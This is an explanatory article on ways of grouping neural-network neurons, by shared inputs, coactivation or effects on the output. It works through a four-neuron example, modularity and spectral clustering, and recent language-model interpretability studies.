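# Clustering neurons by upstream inputs, downstream effects or coactivation statistics

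## What does it mean for neurons to belong together?

An artificial neural network, such as an image classifier or a language model, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It is made of small units called neurons, arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of an image or a numerical code for a piece of text. Each later layer receives numbers that earlier layers produced, and the last layer gives the output. Researchers who want to know how a trained network arrives at its output often sort its neurons into groups, hoping that each group does one recognizable job. This requires a rule for deciding when two neurons belong together. Researchers use several such rules, and one may group neurons that another separates.

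A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a constant, the weight of that connection, and adds up the products along with one more constant, the bias. Usually it then passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. People cluster the neurons in the hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and the output. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, a layer slides each filter across the whole picture, and the grid of numbers from one filter is a channel. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) counts each channel as one neuron.

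Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the network's error. For each weight, the training program computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. No one assigns roles to neurons during this process, so researchers have to discover any division of labor in the finished network. Gradients help with that too, because researchers can compute how fast almost any quantity in the network changes with any other, such as a neuron's activation with a pixel, or an output with a neuron's activation. A table of these rates for many quantities is called a Jacobian.

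### Why study groups at all?

Studying neurons one at a time, as many researchers do, can miss neurons that share a job, because each can cover for the others. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". They ablated these neurons, which means they set the activations to zero to see what the model loses. Ablating any one of the six does almost no damage, but ablating all of them changes the probability of the model's first-choice next word by 0.42 on average, compared with an average starting probability of 0.57.

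*NEAT* (2025), a method for finding the neurons behind a given concept, clusters neurons for a related reason. Each neuron might contribute only part of a concept and be significant only in combination with others. If so, intervening on the whole group could also change a model's behavior more robustly than intervening on individual neurons. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) instead clusters neurons to shrink a network, replacing each cluster in a layer with one representative neuron.

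Grouping neurons can make a network easier to interpret by giving a shorter description of it. Hod and colleagues call a network locally specialized to the extent that its parts each perform a comprehensible subtask of the network's task. If a layer of several hundred neurons divides into a dozen such parts, a person has a dozen things to understand instead of several hundred.

### Four ways for two neurons to be alike

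Two neurons have shared inputs if they have similar weights on the same parts of the input. They co-activate if they tend to be active on the same examples in a dataset. They have similar preferred inputs if the same images or texts excite both of them most strongly. Researchers either search a dataset for these inputs or construct them by optimization (feature visualization). Two neurons have shared effects if changes in their activations affect the network's output or loss in the same way.

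Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, divide this list into upstream and downstream similarity. Upstream similarity is how alike two neurons are in the way inputs drive them, which includes shared inputs, co-activation and preferred inputs. Downstream similarity is how alike they are in the way they change the output or the loss.

It is tempting to assume that all of these come to roughly the same thing. (Lange and colleagues expected their own measures to be broadly consistent with each other, and report that they were wrong.) A network with four neurons is enough to show why the assumption fails. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, that vary equally much and independently of each other, so that knowing one is no help in guessing the other. The hidden neurons A and B each copy x1, and C and D each copy x2. There are two outputs:

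y1 = A + C
y2 = B − D

The output y1 is the sum of the inputs x1 and x2, and y2 is their difference. Grouping the neurons by shared inputs gives {A,B}, which receive x1, and {C,D}, which receive x2. Grouping them by shared effects gives {A,C}, which compute the sum, and {B,D}, which compute the difference. Both groupings describe the network correctly. A researcher who wants to know where the network represents x1 needs {A,B}, while one who wants to disable subtraction without affecting addition needs {B,D}.

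Using both kinds of evidence at once does not resolve the conflict. The neuron-merging method just mentioned combines each neuron's input weights, bias and output weights into one list and clusters the lists. This is sensible for compression, but in the four-neuron network, A shares the input half of its list with B and the output half with C, so the result depends on how much each half counts.

### From pairs to groups

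Four neurons can be sorted by eye, but Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in every layer, so researchers need a procedure, and most use some version of the same one. They score every pair of neurons for similarity, put the scores in a square table (the similarity matrix), and then look for a partition, an assignment of every neuron to exactly one group, with high scores inside groups and low scores between them. Allowing only one group per neuron is restrictive because a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things and might belong in several groups.

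Two of the scores that Lange and colleagues use illustrate the first step. For shared inputs, they list the gradients of each neuron's activation with respect to all the inputs. In the example, this list is (1, 0) for A and B, and (0, 1) for C and D. To score a pair of neurons, they multiply their lists entry by entry, add up the products, average over the dataset and take the absolute value. A and B score 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, C and D also score 1, and every other pair scores 0. For shared effects, they do the same with the gradients of the outputs with respect to each neuron, which are (1, 0) for A and C, (0, 1) for B and (0, −1) for D. Now A and C score 1, B and D score 1 because the absolute value removes the minus sign, and every other pair scores 0.

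The second step needs a way to tell a good partition from a bad one. Simply counting the similarity inside groups won't do, because one big group containing everything captures all of it. The standard remedy from network science is the modularity score, Q:

Q = (share of all similarity that lies inside groups) − (share expected there by chance)

Here, "by chance" means that each neuron keeps its total similarity to others but spreads it over partners at random, in proportion to the partners' totals. If a group's neurons hold a fraction f of all the similarity in the matrix, then a fraction f² should fall inside the group by chance. The score is the fraction of similarity that actually falls inside groups, minus the sum of f² over all groups. Brandes, Delling and colleagues point out in *Maximizing Modularity is hard* that this creates a trade-off, because the fraction inside groups is largest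 with a few big groups, while the sum of f² is smallest with many small ones.

In the example's shared-input matrix, all the similarity is in the pairs A–B and C–D, so the partition {A,B},{C,D} has a share of 1 inside its groups. Each group holds half of the total, so the share expected by chance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and Q = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The partition {A,C},{B,D} has no similarity inside its groups and the same chance share, so Q = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. On the shared-effect matrix, the two scores are swapped. A single group of all four neurons scores 1 − 1 = 0 on any matrix, so a partition with negative Q scores worse than leaving the neurons undivided.

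These figures leave out each neuron's similarity to itself, as Lange and colleagues do. Including it would change the −0.5 to 0 and leave the 0.5 unchanged. Lange and colleagues also warn that this chance model comes from the study of random links between nodes and that it is not obvious that it suits functional similarity between neurons, a concern that matters below.

### Finding the partition

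Four objects have only 15 possible partitions, so one can try them all. The number grows very quickly as neurons are added, and Brandes and colleagues proved that finding the partition with the highest Q is NP-hard, whether or not the links are weighted. In practice, people use heuristics that usually find a good partition but aren't guaranteed to find the best one.

In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman gives a shortcut that starts from the matrix of actual similarities minus chance expectations. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Newman takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and puts neurons with positive entries in one group and the rest in the other. He then splits each group the same way until no split raises Q. For the shared-input matrix, the eigenvector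 is (1, 1, −1, −1), which gives the groups {A,B} and {C,D}. If no eigenvalue is positive, no division beats the undivided network, and Newman calls the network indivisible. Lange and colleagues use a variant of this method for a first guess, then improve that guess by reassigning randomly chosen neurons one at a time.

Spectral clustering, the method of Hod and colleagues, also relies on eigenvectors but does not use Q. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) gives the standard account. The method treats neurons as the nodes of a graph, with links as strong as the similarities between them. Each node is assigned a number, and each link adds a penalty equal to its strength times the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. An assignment with a low total penalty therefore gives nearly equal numbers to strongly linked nodes. The graph Laplacian, L = D − W, encodes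 this penalty, where W is the matrix of link strengths and D has each node's total link strength on its diagonal. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are the assignments with the lowest penalties.

In the example, the links are A–B and C–D, and two independent assignments have zero penalty: (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Von Luxburg proves that a graph always has exactly as many independent zero-penalty assignments as it has disconnected pieces. The last step uses each neuron's values in these eigenvectors as its coordinates, so A and B get (1, 0), while C and D get (0, 1). K-means, an ordinary clustering method, then sorts these points into k groups around k centers. In real networks the pieces are never quite disconnected, but strongly linked neurons still tend to have similar coordinates.

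Unlike maximizing Q, spectral clustering requires the researcher to choose the number of groups, k, beforehand. It will return k groups whether or not the network has them. Hod and colleagues used 16 groups for their smaller networks and 32 for the large ones trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labeled photographs.

### How far apart are two partitions?

The Rand index measures how well the partitions from two criteria agree. It is the fraction of all neuron pairs that both partitions put together or both keep apart. The example has six pairs. The shared-input partition joins A–B and C–D, and the shared-effect partition joins A–C and B–D. They agree only on A–D and B–C, which both keep apart, so the Rand index is 2/6, or one third.

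One third sounds like partial agreement. It is in fact worse than random, because any two partitions concur on some pairs by luck. There are three ways to split four neurons into two pairs. Compared with {A,B},{C,D}, one of the three is identical and scores 1, and the other two score one third, so a random choice would average 5/9. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

adjusted Rand index = (Rand index − expected value) / (1 − expected value)

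Identical partitions score 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0. For the example, the formula gives (1/3 − 5/9) / (1 − 5/9) = −0.5. Chacón and Rastrojo (2020) show in *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size* that −0.5 is the lowest value the index can take for any two partitions. By this measure, the two sensible groupings of the four-neuron network disagree as much as any two groupings can. The example is constructed, and trained networks are messier, but Lange and colleagues found little agreement between upstream and downstream groupings in those too.

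### When the inputs move together

With independent inputs, co-activation adds nothing new. The usual measure is correlation, which is 1 when two activations rise and fall together in fixed proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. A and B copy the same input, so their correlation is 1, while A and C have a correlation of 0. The correlation matrix is the same as the shared-input matrix, so it gives the same groups.

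Now suppose the network's weights stay the same but the data changes so that x1 and x2 correlate at 0.9, as two neighboring pixels in a photograph might. The shared-input and shared-effect matrices don't change, because they depend only on the weights. But in the correlation matrix, A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D rise from 0 to 0.9. The six pairs now add up to 1 + 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 5.6, of which {A,B},{C,D} captures 2, a share of 0.36. The share expected by chance is still 0.5, so Q drops to about −0.14.

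| Partition | Q, shared inputs | Q, shared effects | Q, correlation (independent inputs) | Q, correlation (inputs correlated at 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A,B},{C,D} | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.14 |
| {A,C},{B,D} | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.18 |
| {A,B,C,D} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single group has the best score in the last column. The matrix is indivisible in Newman's sense, so no other division would score higher, including those not shown. The two pairs score best when the correlation between the inputs is below 0.5. Above that, the undivided network scores higher than they do.

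The collapse in Q is robust, but whether the split into {A,B} and {C,D} still holds depends on seemingly minor choices. If self-similarities are included, the split scores about +0.03, just enough to keep it. Spectral clustering with k set to 2 also still returns {A,B} and {C,D}, because it must form two groups and this split has the smallest cut.

The choice of chance model also matters. *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013), a paper mostly about stock prices, shows that the ordinary chance term in Q is biased when the matrix holds correlations, and that the bias grows when the true groups differ in size. It also shows that a signal common to all the items can make one all-inclusive group the best partition. Among 445 American stocks, the strongest shared component had an eigenvalue of about 175, where pure noise would have produced at most about 2. The paper proposes subtracting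 the common component before looking for groups. In the four-neuron case that component is 0.95 for every pair, so subtracting it leaves +0.05 for A–B and C–D and −0.05 for the other four pairs, and the original groups reappear. The paper's full method also filters out noise, but its formulas are meant for large matrices, so it doesn't carry over to an example this small. According to *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023), researchers have since used modularity scores with a chance model designed for correlations to find groups in gene expression and in recordings of biological neurons.

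Whether to subtract the coactivation caused by correlated inputs depends on the researcher's goal. If x1 and x2 nearly always move together in the data the network will receive, then it is true, and possibly useful to know, that all four neurons fire together, though this isn't a fact about the weights. Whether a neuron's preferred inputs also reflect correlations in the data depends on how they are found. An artificial input optimized to excite A will have a large x1, and x2 will make no difference, whatever the dataset. If the researcher instead picks the dataset examples that excite A most, then at a correlation of 0.9 many of them will also be among those that excite C most.

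## How are neurons grouped by shared inputs or by firing together?

The simplest way to group neurons by shared inputs is to compare their incoming weights, which needs no data. If wᵢ is the list of weights on neuron i's incoming connections, the usual scores are the dot product of two neurons' lists (multiply them entry by entry and add up the products) and the cosine, which divides out the overall size of the weights:

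dot product = wᵢ · wⱼ

cosine = (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

A cosine of 1 means that two neurons weight their inputs in the same proportions.

In deeper layers, this comparison can miss neurons that get the same information by different routes. Suppose the four-neuron network has a second hidden layer, in which neuron E copies A and neuron F copies B. E's incoming weights are (1, 0, 0, 0) and F's are (0, 1, 0, 0), so their dot product is 0, yet both neurons carry x1. Near-duplicates like A and B occur in practice. Lange and colleagues found that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches neurons off, pushes groups of neurons toward copying one another.

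Input sensitivity, the gradient-based score for shared inputs from the four-neuron example, avoids this problem because it goes all the way back to the network's input. With gᵢ(x) for neuron i's list of gradients on input x, the formula is

input sensitivity = | average over inputs of gᵢ(x) · gⱼ(x) |

E and F both have the gradient list (1, 0), so they score 1. The absolute value comes after averaging, so two neurons whose gradients agree on half the inputs and oppose each other equally on the other half score 0.

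For ReLU neurons in the first hidden layer, the formula simplifies. The gradient of such a neuron is its weight list when the neuron is active and all zeros when it isn't, so

input sensitivity = (share of inputs on which both are active) × | wᵢ · wⱼ |

The measure therefore already reflects some co-activation. For example, two neurons with exactly opposite weights and no bias are never active together, and they score 0 even though they respond to the same part of the input.

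Lan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community*, group neurons by their pattern of strong connections to the neighboring layers. They then use input sensitivity as one part of a score for choosing the number of groups. In a digit classifier with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, they chose 14, 15 and 10 groups, respectively.

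In their weight-based graph, Hod and colleagues link neurons in adjacent layers by the absolute value of the weight between them, rather than comparing lists of weights. Two neurons in the same layer have no link, but they tend to land in the same group if they connect strongly to the same neurons in the layer before or after. The groups therefore reflect a mixture of upstream and downstream similarity. Hod and colleagues tested these groups by disabling them.

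### From weights to covariance

To measure whether neurons fire together, a researcher runs the network on a dataset and compares the activations h. The basic measure is covariance, and correlation is its normalized form:

covariance = average over inputs of (hᵢ − mean of hᵢ)(hⱼ − mean of hⱼ)

correlation = covariance / √(variance of hᵢ × variance of hⱼ)

For linear neurons one can work out exactly how covariance relates to the weights. Put the weight lists in the rows of a matrix W, so that h = Wx. Subtracting the means gives h − h̄ = W(x − x̄), and therefore

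Cov(h) = average of (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ = W [average of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ] Wᵀ = W Σ Wᵀ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The table of weight dot products is WWᵀ. Input sensitivity gives the same table with the signs removed, because the gradients of a linear neuron are its weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated and all have the same variance σ², then Σ is σ² times the identity matrix, and the covariance is just σ²WWᵀ. Without both conditions, the two tables don't match in general.

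Unequal input variances can also make neurons' weight similarity differ from their correlation, as correlated inputs did in the four-neuron network. Let P = x1 + x2 and M = x1 − x2. Their weight lists are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a dot product of 0. If the inputs are uncorrelated, and x1 has a variance of 9 and x2 a variance of 1, the covariance of P and M is 9 − 1 = 8. Each neuron has a variance of 10, so their correlation is 0.8. They are strongly correlated because most of the variation in both comes from x1.

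Weight similarity is not necessarily the better guide here, because it depends on the units of the inputs. If someone rescales x1 to a variance of 1, the same neurons need the weights (3, 1) and (3, −1) to compute the same thing, and the cosine between those weights is now also 0.8. Beyond the first hidden layer, the inputs are other neurons' activations, which can differ a great deal in scale.

### Choices that change the groups

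Neurons can be grouped by the covariance or the correlation of their activations. Multiplying one neuron's activations by ten also multiplies its covariance with every other neuron by ten, but leaves its correlations unchanged. Lange and colleagues cite earlier work in favor of covariance, which suggests that directions of large variation matter more for learning and match differences that people perceive. But with covariance, a few highly variable neurons could dominate the score for a whole layer, which is a reason to use correlation. They computed both, and the choice made little difference to the groups in their small digit classifiers.

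Hod and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank before correlating, because they saw no reason to expect linear relationships between neurons in a nonlinear network. If one neuron outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four inputs and another outputs 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, their ordinary correlation is 0.82 and their Spearman correlation is 1. The researchers then squared each correlation, which removes the sign and widens the gap between strong and weak correlations. For example, 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.3 becomes 0.09.

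Hod and colleagues correlated neurons' values before the ReLU rather than after it, because they expected the size of a negative value to carry information about whether a feature is present. The choice can change the result a lot. If two neurons have values x and −x before the ReLU, and x follows a bell curve centered on zero, their correlation is −1 there but about −0.47 after the ReLU, so the squared correlation falls from 1 to 0.22. For convolutional channels, though, they first summed the absolute values over the whole grid, which makes a strongly negative channel look like a strongly positive one and undoes some of the benefit.

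**Negative correlation.** A neuron that is active for singular subjects and one that is active for plural subjects both carry grammatical number, but they probably push the verb toward opposite forms. NeuroX, a software toolkit for analyzing neurons, groups such pairs together by default. It defines the distance between two neurons as 1 − |r|, where r is their correlation, because oppositely correlated neurons may represent the same knowledge. It then merges clusters if the average distance between them is at most 0.5. Users can switch to 1 − r, which keeps such pairs apart. According to the documentation, a second clustering function in the toolkit should give identical results, but it uses 1 − r, so the two functions treat negative correlations differently by default.

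**Neurons that are active on almost everything.** The crudest co-activation measure is a count nᵢⱼ of the inputs on which both neurons are active. Engineers who split networks into experts, parts that run only when needed, often start from such counts. The trouble is that two neurons that are each active on 900 of 1,000 inputs will share about 810 of them by luck. A standard correction is the z-score:

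z = (nᵢⱼ − nᵢnⱼ/N) / (standard deviation of nᵢⱼ by chance)

Here nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of inputs on which neurons i and j are active, N is the total number of inputs, and "by chance" means that each neuron's active inputs are picked at random. If the two busy neurons share 815 inputs, their z-score is only 1.8. Two neurons that are each active on 20 inputs and share 15 of them have a z-score of about 24.

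With this chance model, z equals the correlation between the two neurons' on/off patterns times √(N − 1). Unlike correlation, z therefore grows with the size of the dataset. On ten million inputs, a correlation of only 0.0025 gives a z-score of about 8. A high z-score means that an association is almost certainly real, but not that it is strong. Shilov and colleagues use z-scores, but they count how often two neurons are both influential rather than both active. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which rank among the most influential in their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

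### Partitioning a whole language model

In a language model, the choice of texts largely determines which co-activation groups a researcher can find. Someone who collects mathematics texts and looks for neurons active on them has already assumed that mathematics is one of the model's functions. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* by grouping neurons and texts at the same time. Each of their K modules pairs a set of neurons with a set of texts on which those neurons are unusually active. Every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module, and a module can span all layers.

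The method starts from a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each text. An entry is the neuron's average absolute activation over the tokens of the text (words or pieces of words), standardized so that each row has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes the advantage of always-on neurons, although it also magnifies whatever slight variation such neurons have. The score of a partition is a product:

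score = (average entry inside the modules) × (balance)

balance = K / (sum over modules of 1 / (number of neurons × number of texts))

The balance term is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, which drops sharply if even one module is tiny. Without this term, the procedure could produce one huge module and many trivial ones.

To find a good partition, the algorithm starts from a clustering such as k-means. It holds the texts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest score. Then it holds the neurons fixed and does the same for the texts. It repeats both steps until no neuron or text moves. As with the modularity heuristics, the result may not be the best possible partition.

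Yu and colleagues ran this on three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used 8,400 texts from an instruction dataset, with 1,200 in each of seven categories: coding, math, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. The baselines were k-means, a faster variant of it, agglomerative clustering, spectral clustering and spectral co-clustering. For a second test, they represented each text by the average activation of each of the K modules and trained a simple classifier to predict the text's category. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The table gives the results for the largest model, with accuracy from logistic regression on 1,400 held-out texts.

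| Modules (K) | Score in millions, new method | Score in millions, best baseline | Accuracy, new method | Accuracy, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 16.9 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 13.8 | 7.7 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

The new method's higher scores are not very informative, because it maximizes the score and the baselines don't. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The new method was the most accurate in all 24 combinations of model, K and classifier, but its advantage was often small. With logistic regression, it ranged from 0.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Plain k-means already reaches 79% accuracy with 15 modules.

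Besides preventing trivial modules, the balance term rewards modules of equal size. The 7-billion-parameter model has about 530,000 of these neurons, so splitting them and the 7,000 training texts into five equal parts would give a balance of about 149 million. The method's partition reached 145 million, and with more modules the balance stayed within about 4% of the maximum. The modules are nearly equal in size because of this term, so their sizes don't show that the model divides its neurons evenly between functions.

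To name the modules, Yu and colleagues gave another language model the texts that most activated each one. With five modules, the descriptions were persona instructions, short direct queries, non-English text, creative writing, and competitive programming problems. With 20, the programming module split into narrower ones, such as code analysis and debugging. These are sensible categories of text, but it is less clear that they correspond to functions. The module for short, direct queries could be a group of neurons that retrieve information, which is roughly how the paper labels it. It could also be a group that is more active near the beginning of any text, since the first few tokens make up more of the average when the text is short. In the ten-module partition of the 3-billion-parameter model, the neurons for such queries are most numerous in layers 1 and 2, which fits the second explanation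 at least as well. Yu and colleagues didn't disable any modules to see what the model would lose.

### When a common topic makes neurons fire together

Neurons with different functions can be active together because the same texts involve both functions, which is a general difficulty for clustering by coactivation. Suppose one neuron detects imperative verbs ("chop", "stir") and another detects units of measurement, both of which are common in recipes. Suppose also that recipes are 10% of the texts, that each neuron is active on 80% of recipes and 5% of other texts, and that the neurons are independent within each group of texts. Each neuron is then active on 12.5% of all texts, and both are active on 6.6%, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. Their correlation is 0.46 across all texts, but 0 within the recipes and 0 within the other texts.

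Correcting for popular neurons doesn't help, because neither neuron is especially popular. Their z-score on 1,000 texts would be about 15. Computing the correlation separately within each topic works here but requires knowing the topics. Even then, a correlation within "recipes" might come from a narrower topic such as baking. And if a group represents the topic itself, this correction would tend to remove the group.

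Yu and colleagues' dataset probably makes the problem worse. They kept only texts that clearly belonged to one of the seven categories, so the topics are unusually distinct, and topic differences should account for more of the co-activation than they would in ordinary text. Their classifier can't detect the problem, because a module made of the verb neuron and the unit neuron from the recipe example would predict very well whether a text is a recipe.

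Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, had to deal with a similar objection. They compared the neurons behind 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Their six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters. They did not select neurons by co-activation. For each task they wrote pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and scored each neuron by

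attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient of the answer

where the last factor is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. The subtraction already gives some protection against a common topic, because a neuron that is equally active on both prompts scores 0.

Each task was represented by its top 0.1% of neurons, and the overlap between two tasks was the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap produced groups that matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

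But tasks in the same domain also use similar words, so Han and colleagues repeated the clustering with four measures of how similar the prompts themselves are:

| Basis for clustering the tasks | Agreement with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) |
|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| Sentence meaning (SBERT, a sentence-encoding model) | 0.39 |
| Average word meaning (GloVe word vectors) | 0.36 |
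| Shared vocabulary (TF-IDF, weighted word counts) | 0.12 |
| Input embeddings of Qwen2.5-32B | 0.04 |

Wording and meaning alone don't reproduce the neuron result. The researchers also used regression to estimate how much being in the same domain increases the overlap between two tasks when prompt similarity is held constant. The increase was between 0.38 and 0.47 standard deviations with three of the similarity measures, but only 0.14 with SBERT, though that is still statistically significant. The smaller SBERT estimate suggests that similar meaning accounts for a good part of the overlap within domains. A regression can't cleanly separate meaning from domain, because physical reasoning tasks are about physical objects. Format could also contribute, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template.

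As another check, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters that encodes the meanings of many of the words but can't do most of the tasks. The only clear division was between language and everything else. This is evidence that the prompts don't produce the four domains by themselves. It is weaker evidence against an effect of meaning, because such a small model probably also encodes the prompts' meanings more crudely.

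The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change neurons' activations. Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did a different task, replaced their activations with those from that task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average if the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points if they weren't. These drops are larger than those from disabling neurons, because the swapped activations push the model toward the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with swapping and 6.2 with activations set to zero, against less than 1 point on tasks in other domains. A shared topic wouldn't by itself explain why disabling these neurons harms one kind of task so much more than another, though it could explain why the same neurons are active. These results don't show that co-activation is enough to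 group neurons, because Han and colleagues also used the neurons' effect on the answer to select them.

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) reports a case where zeroing neurons separates a topic from something that often accompanies it. One neuron in Qwen3.8-27B responds mostly to descriptions of tipping points, but also a little to ecology and thermodynamics, where tipping points are a common subject. When Nordfors zeroed a whole set of "tipping point" neurons, about 4% of the model's total, the model stopped naming that pattern in a text on ecosystem collapse but still named ecology as the subject. Zeroing the ecology set had the reverse effect. This is weak evidence because the paper has a single author, doesn't describe how the neuron sets were found, and presents selected examples.

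The scoring also makes the damage look cleaner than it was. With the tipping-point neurons set to zero, the model still named ecology, but it described the text as ecological nonsense full of invented terms.

Other results also count against inferring what a group does from what it is associated with. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) grouped blocks of weights, not neurons, by the skills they were linked to. Further training of the blocks linked to a skill did not clearly improve accuracy more than training the same number of random blocks. This evidence is indirect, because the best blocks to train for a skill may not be the ones the model uses to perform it. More direct evidence comes from Shilov and colleagues, whose groups built from activation strength alone passed causal tests on no more prompts than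 shuffled groups did.

Neurons can also have the same effect on the output without ever firing together, so a lack of co-activation doesn't show that their functions differ. Suppose one neuron promotes a closing parenthesis in program code and another promotes it in ordinary prose. If each is active on 1% of texts and never on the same one, their correlation is about −0.01. They would look unrelated on every co-activation measure, including those that count negative correlation as similarity.

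## How are neurons grouped by their effects on the output?

The two closing-parenthesis neurons are never active on the same text, but both raise the same output, so a measure that compares effects should pair them. The simplest such measure is the cosine between their outgoing weight vectors, vᵢ and vⱼ.

*Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of individual neurons in a language model, describes six neurons whose output directions have cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.73 with one another. Another neuron has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with their group's average direction but is active in different contexts, so a co-activation measure could easily separate it from them.

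Outgoing weights only describe a neuron's immediate effect. If one neuron feeds only G, another feeds only H, and G and H both raise the same output, the two neurons have the same effect but a cosine of 0. Output sensitivity, the gradient-based score for shared effects from the four-neuron example, avoids this. With uᵢ(x) for the list of gradients of all the outputs with respect to neuron i on input x,

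output sensitivity = | average over inputs of uᵢ(x) · uⱼ(x) |

In the last hidden layer, the outputs are weighted sums of the activations, so uᵢ is the list of outgoing weights and the score is | vᵢ · vⱼ |. In earlier layers, the gradient sums the contributions of all paths from the neuron to the output that are active on that input.

A gradient measures how the output would change if a neuron's activation rose, even if the neuron is currently inactive. On program code, the prose neuron has an activation of 0, but raising it would probably still promote a closing parenthesis. Clustering by output sensitivity can therefore pair neurons that are never active together.

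Multiplying by the activation gives what the neuron contributes on this input:

contribution: cᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) uᵢ(x)

A silent neuron now contributes nothing, so the grouping again depends on which neurons activate together. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by the cosine between their contributions to the five highest-scoring next tokens. A second cosine compares how much each input token drives the two neurons. *ADAG* combines the two cosines with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low, and averages the result over the prompts in which both neurons matter. If there are no such prompts, the score is 0, so the two parenthesis neurons would look unrelated again.

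The harmonic mean makes this criterion strict. In the four-neuron network, A and B share inputs but not effects, and A and C share effects but not inputs. Every pair scores 0, so each neuron forms its own cluster.

### Which output?

"Effect on the output" can mean several things. A classifier or language model first computes a score for each possible answer (a logit), then turns the scores into probabilities. If yₜ is the score of token t and pₖ is the probability of token k, then

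log pₜ = yₜ − log Σₖ exp(yₖ)

and its gradient with respect to neuron i is

∂yₜ/∂hᵢ − Σₖ pₖ ∂yₖ/∂hᵢ

This is the neuron's effect on the token's score minus its probability-weighted average effect on all scores. A neuron that raises every score equally has a large gradient list uᵢ but no effect on any probability.

Whether two neurons count as alike can also depend on the choice of target. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to each of "are" and "is". One neuron raises the score of "are", and another lowers the score of "is" by the same amount. Their gradient lists are (1, 0) and (0, −1), so their output sensitivity is 0. But the gradient of the log probability of "are" is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the first neuron and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for the second, so both have the same effect on the model's choice between the two words.

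The gradient of a single token's log probability takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives it for every neuron. Shilov and colleagues use the log probability of the model's own top prediction. A single token's gradient gives each neuron only one number per prompt, so distinguishing neurons by more than that number's size and sign requires comparing them across many prompts.

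The loss is also a single number, but it depends on the correct answer rather than the answer the model scores highest. For most classifiers it is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct answer. Its gradient with respect to the correct answer's score has size 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Measures based on the loss therefore mostly reflect inputs where the network gives the correct answer a low probability.

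### Neurons with opposite effects

Taking absolute values puts B and D in the same group, even though raising B increases y2 and raising D decreases it. Lange and colleagues require nonnegative scores, partly because the chance model in the modularity score treats similarities as probabilities, which can't be negative.

Whether B and D belong together depends on what the group is for. Someone who wants to disable subtraction should remove both. But adding the same amount to both activations doesn't increase y2, because the two changes cancel.

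Arora and colleagues wanted groups they could use to steer a model, so they set negative cosines to 0 instead of taking their absolute values. They measured the share of neuron pairs within groups whose contributions had opposite signs on every output. On questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, the share was 0.1% with 16 groups and 0.0% with 64. Three standard clustering methods, applied directly to the combined lists of input and output effects, gave shares between 10.3% and 22.5%.

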